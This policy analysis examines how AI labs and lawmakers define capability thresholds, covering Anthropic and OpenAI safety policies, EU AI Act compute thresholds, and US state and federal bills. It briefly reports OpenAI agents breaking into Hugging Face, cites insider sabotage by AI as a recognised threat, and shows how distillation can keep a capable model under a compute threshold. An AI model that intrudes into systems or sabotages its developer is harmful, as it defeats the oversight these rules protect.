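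Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as at least double the rate of progress. In its example, more computing power and better methods together bring a ninefold improvement in a normal year. At double the rate, a year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). The rate must be at least double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly be a large part of the cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

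In November 2026 an outside estimate came very close to this figure. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. In Anthropic's example, 1.9 times the normal rate would mean a 65-fold improvement in a year, with a confidence interval from 27-fold to about 470-fold.

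More data could narrow that interval, so whether the true figure is above or below two is a question of evidence. But METR measured progress on clearly defined tasks, while Anthropic's threshold is about "aggregate capabilities". Applying the threshold therefore requires deciding how much weight to give to messier work, such as choosing which experiment to run. Two people could accept every number in METR's assessment and still disagree about whether aggregate progress had doubled, partly because they disagree about what "aggregate" should include.

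This dispute matters more than the one about "novel" because the threshold for automated research brings much heavier duties. Anthropic would have to log and analyse all its critical development work and pursue ambitious new security projects. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would also have to delay development until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

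### The threshold that kept changing

Anthropic has reworded this threshold several times while its models got better at research. According to its list of updates, it split the threshold in two in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work", and the higher was a dramatic acceleration in progress. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised this threshold again in April and July.

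The July version has no entry-level threshold. Its nearest equivalent, the ability to replace Anthropic's entire research staff, is a far higher standard. A critic could fairly point out that Anthropic dropped the lower threshold just as models were becoming able to do junior researchers' work. Anthropic can partly answer this criticism, because it had said that the main danger at the entry level was AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, and the policy now has a separate threshold for that. The new threshold depends on how much access and trust the systems have, as well as how capable they are, which seems a better guide to the danger than capability alone.

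The July change concerned what to compare progress with. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the speed of progress, but AI tools doubled it again, returning it to its normal rate. AI would then be responsible for half of all progress. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because there would be no particular reason to expect the rate to rise. It wrote that the threshold was meant to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

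This choice is reasonable if the threshold is supposed to warn of runaway progress. It also makes the threshold harder to reach. Someone who mainly feared that a company could no longer do its research without AI would have chosen the other comparison. The meaning of "acceleration" doesn't determine which comparison to use, so Anthropic was engineering a concept, and it chose based on the danger it wanted to detect.

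### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". It said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met a goal set the previous autumn, "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". Some of these tasks would keep a skilled person busy for a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which would be able to set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026).

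Two months later OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Task | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| 4–8 hours of human work | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
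| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

A system that fails at more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks could still be a research intern, because the table counts only tasks that the agents finished unaided. OpenAI's definition says "under human direction", and human interns ask for help too. In the six months before the September announcement, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed somebody to step in at least once. If we call a system that succeeds with help intern-1 and one that usually succeeds alone intern-2, the figures support OpenAI's claim to have intern-1 and count against any claim to have intern-2.

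The word "can" is unclear in a more important way, because OpenAI didn't say how often an intern has to succeed. An agent that finishes one three-day task in a hundred can, in a sense, carry out such tasks, but it is too unreliable to be hired for them. OpenAI's November figures only cover tasks of up to eight hours. Between the two groups of tasks in the table, the length roughly doubled and the success rate fell by about a quarter. If the rate fell by the same proportion with each further doubling, agents would complete about 20 per cent of three-day tasks unaided. This estimate is very weak because it relies on only two points. For other people to check its claim properly, OpenAI would need to publish the actual success rate on three-day tasks.

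The improvement since March is also hard to interpret. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the higher success rates may partly reflect better choices of tasks. OpenAI could check this by giving old and new models the same tasks.

Nothing in OpenAI's safety policy depends on the phrase "research intern", so announcing one created no duty. Meeting Anthropic's old threshold, "fully automate entry-level AI research work", would have created duties, but the system OpenAI described doesn't seem to meet it, because it needs help with most of the longer tasks. A company can therefore advertise a research intern and deny, without contradiction, that it has automated entry-level research.

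The Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy also uses a vague phrase, a "superhuman research-scientist" agent. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical article, asks how this differs from the superhuman performance that models already show at some narrow tasks. A model that designs experiments better than any scientist but can't tell an important result from a trivial one might or might not count. OpenAI could settle this now by listing which parts of a scientist's job the agent must do.

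### Companies that grade themselves

A company that defines a threshold, tests its own model and can revise the definition has a conflict of interest, because crossing the threshold may delay a product or require expensive security. The company can benefit without lying by choosing the more convenient of two reasonable readings whenever a word is unclear.

Anthropic's policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation". The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if Anthropic has left important information out of the public version *and* has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated research. So if Anthropic wrongly concludes that no model has crossed it, the policy doesn't require an outside review that could catch the mistake, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can still ask for one. METR's assessment was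 also an outside check, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Google DeepMind's policy has a similar weakness. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment and has limited external accountability.

Outsiders may know a company's rule without knowing how the company will interpret it, as with OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought this should put the model at the Critical level and said that otherwise OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The same article included the view that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker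 deep control of an operating system. People could agree about what the agents had done and still disagree about the level, so at that stage the dispute was at least partly about the meaning of "Critical".

OpenAI later had stronger evidence about a newer model, Astra. On 7 August it restricted work on the model because preliminary results suggested Critical abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold because, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The word "many" helps explain why a single break-in might not have been enough.

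That decision counts against the suspicion that companies will always interpret their thresholds in their own favour. In the week after the August restrictions, OpenAI's use of computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the workloads it tracked. Increased use by other models offset about 85 per cent of that reduction, so the threshold hardly slowed the company's research as a whole. Two days after declaring Astra Critical, OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards.

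Meanwhile, OpenAI was rewriting the policy itself, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August, when Astra was already close to the threshold. OpenAI had good reasons for a rewrite because the break-in had exposed serious problems. But a company that changes its rules while a model is about to trigger them should publish exactly what it changed. OpenAI's record on this is mixed. When it revised the policy in 2025, it removed persuasion from the risks the policy covers, and Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's list of changes was incomplete.

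### Why companies want room to change their minds

The companies have reasons other than self-interest to keep their thresholds flexible, since a company that could never revise a threshold would be stuck with its early mistakes. In 2024, Anthropic stopped committing itself to particular tests because fixed tests might miss new dangers or lead to too much caution about old ones. It had also planned to increase its safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own, but later concluded that this ability, at the level it had specified, didn't justify the increase.

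Tests also become less informative as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A threshold based on a 2024 benchmark would be precise but nearly useless by now.

Anthropic gives another reason for loosening its promises about what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This may be true, but it is a reason to change what a company must do after a threshold is crossed, not how the threshold is defined. A company can admit that its model has crossed a threshold and then argue that pausing would do more harm than good. Anthropic's policy allows for this by requiring the board and the trust to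 approve the risk report if such an argument plays a major role.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also starting to rely less on lists of required safeguards and more on arguments. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems won't cause a catastrophe. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing the most advanced training runs. Making arguments allows developers to consider dangers that nobody listed in advance. But "strong" is at least as vague as "significant", and Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. To solve this, it would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are good enough.

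OpenAI took a step in that direction in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a trial in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work inside the company under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. They will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. But under the 2025 policy, OpenAI's leaders still decide whether a model is High or Critical. The critic of its self-improvement threshold had found that the report on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement.

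Outside assessors would be most useful when a company changes its wording. They could judge the next model under both the old and new definitions and publish both verdicts. The company could then show that the change hadn't exempted the model from any duty if the verdicts matched, and everyone would know which duties had depended on the new wording if they differed.

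## Definitions of AI in European and American law

Anthropic changed the wording of one capability threshold three times in 2026. Legislators can't revise a statute that often, so they have to choose words that will still work for systems nobody has built yet.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, relies on three main definitions: "AI system", "general-purpose AI model", and general-purpose model "with systemic risk". A court can apply these definitions without deciding whether a machine understands anything, but some cases are still unclear.

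### Is a loan formula an AI system?

Suppose a bank has records of 50,000 old loans, each marked as repaid or not. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI, to find the formula that best fits them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 4d + 0.8m

Here *p* is the estimated chance that an applicant won't repay, *d* is the applicant's debt as a share of yearly income, and *m* is the number of payments missed in the past year. Someone who owes half a year's income and has missed one payment gets a *z* of −0.2 and a *p* of about 45 per cent. The bank's computer automatically refuses anyone whose *p* is above 30 per cent.

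Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines "AI system". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (February 2025) divide the definition into seven elements.

| Element of Article 3(1) | How the Commission reads it | The loan program |
|---|---|---|
| "Machine-based" | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum or even biological computers | Yes |
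| "Varying levels of autonomy" | Produces outputs that no person exactly specifies, even if a person types in the data | Yes |
| "May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Optional, because of the word "may" | It doesn't adapt, but it needn't |
| "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that developers wrote in, or that its behaviour or training data imply | Yes, to fit past repayments |
| "Infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Its builders used machine learning, or knowledge that the system reasons from | Apparently yes |
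| "Predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad kinds of output | Yes, a prediction and a decision |
| "Can influence physical or virtual environments" | Has an effect on its surroundings | Yes, the applicant gets no loan |

Inference is the most important element. An introductory passage of the Act excludes systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons". Software derived the bank's numbers, 4 and 0.8, from the old loans. If an experienced loan officer had picked the same numbers, the resulting program would refuse exactly the same people, but it wouldn't be an AI system. As with McDermott's lookup table, we can't tell which program is the AI system without knowing where it came from.

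The Commission's exceptions make the loan program harder to classify. It excludes systems that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", saying they don't go beyond "basic data processing". But it also says that basic data processing involves no learning at any stage, and the loan program learned from 50,000 examples. It also excludes programs whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" could match, but its examples, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, are much cruder than the bank's formula. The Commission counts spam filters and fraud detectors as AI because they learn from examples that people have labelled, as the loan program did.

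The loan program is probably an AI system. It has every element that Article 3(1) requires, and the exception for regression seems to apply to systems that speed up calculations, not ones that decide who gets a loan. The bank's lawyers could still argue the opposite, since the Commission, in its guidelines, treats many years of established use as a sign that a method falls outside the definition. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

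The Commission's guidelines exclude chess programs that look ahead through possible moves and score positions by rules of thumb, without learning from data. That broadly describes Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yet the same guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI.

If the bank and its regulator agree about how the program works, their dispute over whether it is an "AI system" is wholly verbal, but losing it could be expensive for the bank. The Act treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties to test, document and supervise them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the Act's 2026 amendments, those duties now start in December 2027. The same classification might make little difference to a shop that used the method to forecast umbrella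 sales, because the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". LeCun and Hassabis could disagree about whether a model meets that description, so the Commission chose a measure that companies could calculate. This measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model.

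Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls this "not an absolute rule". A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and a versatile model may still qualify if its training took fewer than 10^23.

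The figure was 10^22 in the draft, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest models it had used as examples came from academics and non-profits and weren't typical of what the Act should cover. By July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the higher figure, as The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported.

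Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

The two figures have different legal force. The Commission chose 10^23 itself, as an indication of how it will read the Act. The 10^25 figure is in the Act, and a company that disagrees with the presumption has to produce the evidence against it. The procedure works like this:

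1. The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25, or of learning that it will. This often means before training starts, because companies plan their computing in advance.
2. It can send evidence that the model isn't among the most advanced, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them.
3. The Commission decides whether this evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question.
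4. If the Commission says no, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so arguing doesn't buy any time. If it says yes, the duties end, but it can reopen the case when the facts change.

The company can't cite its model's refusal of dangerous requests as evidence that the model is safe, because the European Commission regards such safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission also says it will consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations when it assesses the company's evidence. That is slightly unfair, since the company is trying to show that compute is a bad guide to this particular model.

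*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), the EU's main revision of the Act that year, left these definitions unchanged. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note in February listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to pass the 10^25 mark.

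The threshold now has consequences because, since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### California, New York and Congress

California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law defines a frontier model as one that is trained on a broad data set using more than 10^26 operations, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to many tasks. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total number of operations, so an update can bring a model above the threshold.

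Here the number is part of the definition rather than a presumption, so a developer above 10^26 can't avoid coverage by showing that its model is mediocre, and the state can't add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. This rigidity is easier to accept because the duties are fairly light. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes them as mainly publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports, reporting critical incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. The law also uses a $500 million revenue test to account for company size, according to *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

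New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The definition also covered a model that a developer had made from a frontier model by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

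"The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which is law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced one. A definition that triggers such powers needs more care than the one in California's SB 53. A developer whose harmless model is covered by mistake only has to write some reports under SB 53, but under a law that requires approval, it couldn't sell the model until an official agreed.

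The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, does define artificial superintelligence. Roughly, it means AI that can pursue broad goals by itself for long periods, can at least match people in most cognitive domains, and might be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. Many people would call this AGI, since it requires only matching people, and "most" domains raises the same difficulty as OpenAI's "most economically valuable work". The bill requires companies to submit a system for testing if training it took more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the system meets this definition.

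### What the number catches and misses

The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when a model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

The table applies this formula to two unnamed models from the European Commission's examples and to two well-known models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so *P* is 37 billion.

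| Model | Parameters per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | None |
| Commission's Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 |

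Model A is six times the size of Model C, but only Model C passes the threshold, because it was trained on far more text. The Act itself suggests a billion parameters as a sign of generality, which would reverse both results.

The threshold fares worse when Llama is compared with DeepSeek. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, and a few months later DeepSeek turned its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 with comparatively little extra training. R1 was far better than Llama 3.1 at mathematics, partly because it wrote out long working before it answered. Yet Llama's training took over 11 times as many operations as V3's, so the EU's presumption covers Llama but not R1. A model like Llama 3.1 released today would be presumed to match the most advanced models, though it plainly would not.

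Training compute also doesn't measure what happens after training. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, but its training compute was the same each time. A model that thinks for an hour about each question may be much more dangerous than the same model answering at once, even though its training compute is the same in both cases.

Distillation can also keep a capable model below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose a company trains a large model using 5 × 10^25 operations, then uses it to write a trillion tokens of worked solutions. The company trains a smaller "student" model with 30 billion parameters on these solutions and nine trillion tokens of ordinary text. Training the student takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^24, operations. If the large model has 500 billion parameters, writing the solutions takes another 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12, or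 10^24. The total is 2.8 × 10^24, well below the threshold, because the European Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the large model. The student could still be very good at the kinds of problems the solutions cover.

New York's original wording was meant to close this gap, but it might not have covered the student either. A chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second and is busy half the time would need about 1.6 million hours for this work. At $2 an hour, the computing costs about $3 million, which is below the $5 million limit, but at $4 it costs over $6 million. As computing gets cheaper, increasingly capable students will fall below a limit set in dollars.

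The European Commission may still designate a model below the EU's 10^25 threshold as having systemic risk. But it had postponed rules on the criteria for doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.

### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule obviously forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought that general words have a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of unclear ones. A judge can't work out what to do about roller skates just by thinking about the word "vehicle". The judge has to choose, and should do so by considering what the rule is for.

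The loan program is a borderline case of an "AI system". A numerical threshold also leaves unclear cases because, although every quantity is either above 10^25 or not, officials still have to decide what to count. If a company generates 100 practice answers and keeps the best ten for training, the European Commission counts the computing for all 100. It doesn't count failed experiments that taught the company's researchers something, although these may have improved the model more. It also accepts estimates with a 30 per cent margin of error, so a model that a company honestly estimates at 8 × 10^24 may be above the threshold.

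When a small model is distilled from a large one, the phrase "computation used for its training" could include or exclude the large model's compute. This is the kind of question Hart described. Counting that compute would cover a distilled model that is good at dangerous work, but also every small model that a phone maker distils to summarise messages. Not counting it would exclude both.

A company might also never sell its best model, and use it only to do research and build other products. The Act applies to models that companies place "on the market", but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that this exempts unsold models. People will read the phrase narrowly if they think the Act exists to protect customers, but not if they think it exists to prevent disasters, since a model that is never sold can still break into other people's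 computers.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected that purpose matters even in Hart's clear cases. Suppose some veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. It is certainly a vehicle, but it isn't clear that the rule should keep it out. The Commission reasons as Fuller did about the speech transcriber. The model's training compute is ten times the threshold, but the Commission still excludes it because it isn't the sort of thing the rule is about. California's definition also requires generality, but it covers any general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, however weak the model is.

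### Rules and standards

Legislators can choose how much to leave to such judgments. A speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a law against driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the two differ mainly in when somebody works out what the law requires. Officials set a speed limit before anyone drives, whereas drivers have to guess what speed is unreasonable and a court decides afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often.

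Suppose a rule that sets a good compute threshold costs €10 million to work out and €10,000 to apply to each model, while a standard such as "among the most advanced models" costs €1 million to write and €200,000 to apply to each model. The rule is then cheaper overall if there are more than about 47 models. If the threshold goes out of date and officials have to work it out three times over the same period, the rule is cheaper only above about 150 models.

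These figures are invented, but they suggest why the EU uses a number to identify general-purpose models, of which there are hundreds. The argument is weaker for the few frontier models, where mistakes have serious consequences and each model deserves careful review. But the Commission may not be able to review many models carefully. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If each model took three people two months, the whole unit could assess 72 models a year if it did nothing else.

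Another reason to use a number is that companies need to know their duties before they spend hundreds of millions on training. They can calculate compute in advance, but they can't know how capable a model will be. The EU's presumption is a sensible compromise between a rule and a standard. Most companies can simply calculate their compute, and the Commission needs to examine capabilities only when a company contests the result or a model below the threshold looks worrying. The compromise works only if the Commission carries out those examinations.

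### Leaving out the word "AI"

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that laws shouldn't use the term "AI" to define what they cover. He thinks a legal definition should include what it needs to and no more, and should be precise, easy to understand, practical to apply and lasting. He argues that existing definitions of AI don't meet the most important of these requirements. He suggests that legislators instead decide which risks they want to reduce and define the sources of those risks. These may be technical methods such as reinforcement learning, uses such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as acting physically on the world.

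This applies the method of elimination to legislation. If the word "AI" is forbidden, a legislator worried about unfair loans has to write a law about automated loan decisions. That law would cover the bank's program whether software or a loan officer chose the numbers. This seems right, because a wrongly refused applicant is no better off if a person invented the formula.

The EU partly followed this approach. Its 2021 proposal sorted systems by how risky their uses were. But a language model has no particular use when its developer trains it, since people can later use the same model to plan a holiday or attack a power station. During the negotiations, governments and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Act now regulates systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability.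 This is consistent with Schuett's approach, which allows for capabilities, but it means that legislators can't rely on a list of uses. Capabilities are also the hardest of the three sources to measure.

Lists of uses also go out of date. The European Union had to amend the Act in 2026 to ban systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, because the original list of forbidden practices didn't mention them. The Act's broad definition of AI didn't ban these systems by itself, but it meant that regulators and penalties were already in place, so legislators only had to add the new practice to the list.

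Words about risk are not always clearer than words about intelligence. The Act treats some AI systems as high-risk if they are a "safety component" of a product, and the EU rewrote that definition in 2026 because the old one risked covering too much. AI that is only for convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. AI that helps an oven brown bread evenly is therefore not a safety component unless a fault in it could start a fire. Disputes about "safety component" are still easier to settle than disputes about "AI system", because engineers can test whether a fault would be dangerous.

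Compute thresholds avoid the word "intelligence", but they fit Schuett's proposal badly. A large number of operations is a proxy for capabilities, which are only part of what makes a system dangerous. It isn't a source of harm in the way that facial recognition can be.

### Who should change the number?

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure or add other benchmarks without a new act of Parliament, but California's legislators kept that power for themselves. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have let a new state agency set the figure from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust its scope, according to a California Legislature committee analysis. Under the final law, a state department reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

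How to update the compute threshold depends on which of two reasonable purposes it serves. If it is meant to track the most advanced models, it should rise as companies train larger ones. But a threshold meant to catch any model that could, say, help a novice make a biological weapon should fall, because better methods let companies reach the same ability with less compute.

Suppose that each year the largest training runs grow fourfold and the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds. After two years, a compute threshold of 10^25 should have risen to 1.6 × 10^26 if its purpose is to identify the largest training runs, and fallen to about 1.1 × 10^24 if its purpose is to identify models with that ability. The first figure is 144 times the second.

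The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities compares models with the most advanced ones, so it supports raising the figure. But a model doesn't become less able to help with a weapon when a better model is released. California's legislators recognized this difficulty in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which state that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law.

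Elected legislators should choose between these purposes, because the choice is political. Working out the figure is then a technical job that an agency can do better and faster. Updating it once a year seems about right, since a threshold from 2023 was already out of date by early 2026, while a figure that changed every month would be useless to a company planning a long training run. Before each change takes effect, the agency should also publish which existing models it would add or remove, so that people would notice if the change exempted a model that was still good at breaking into computers.
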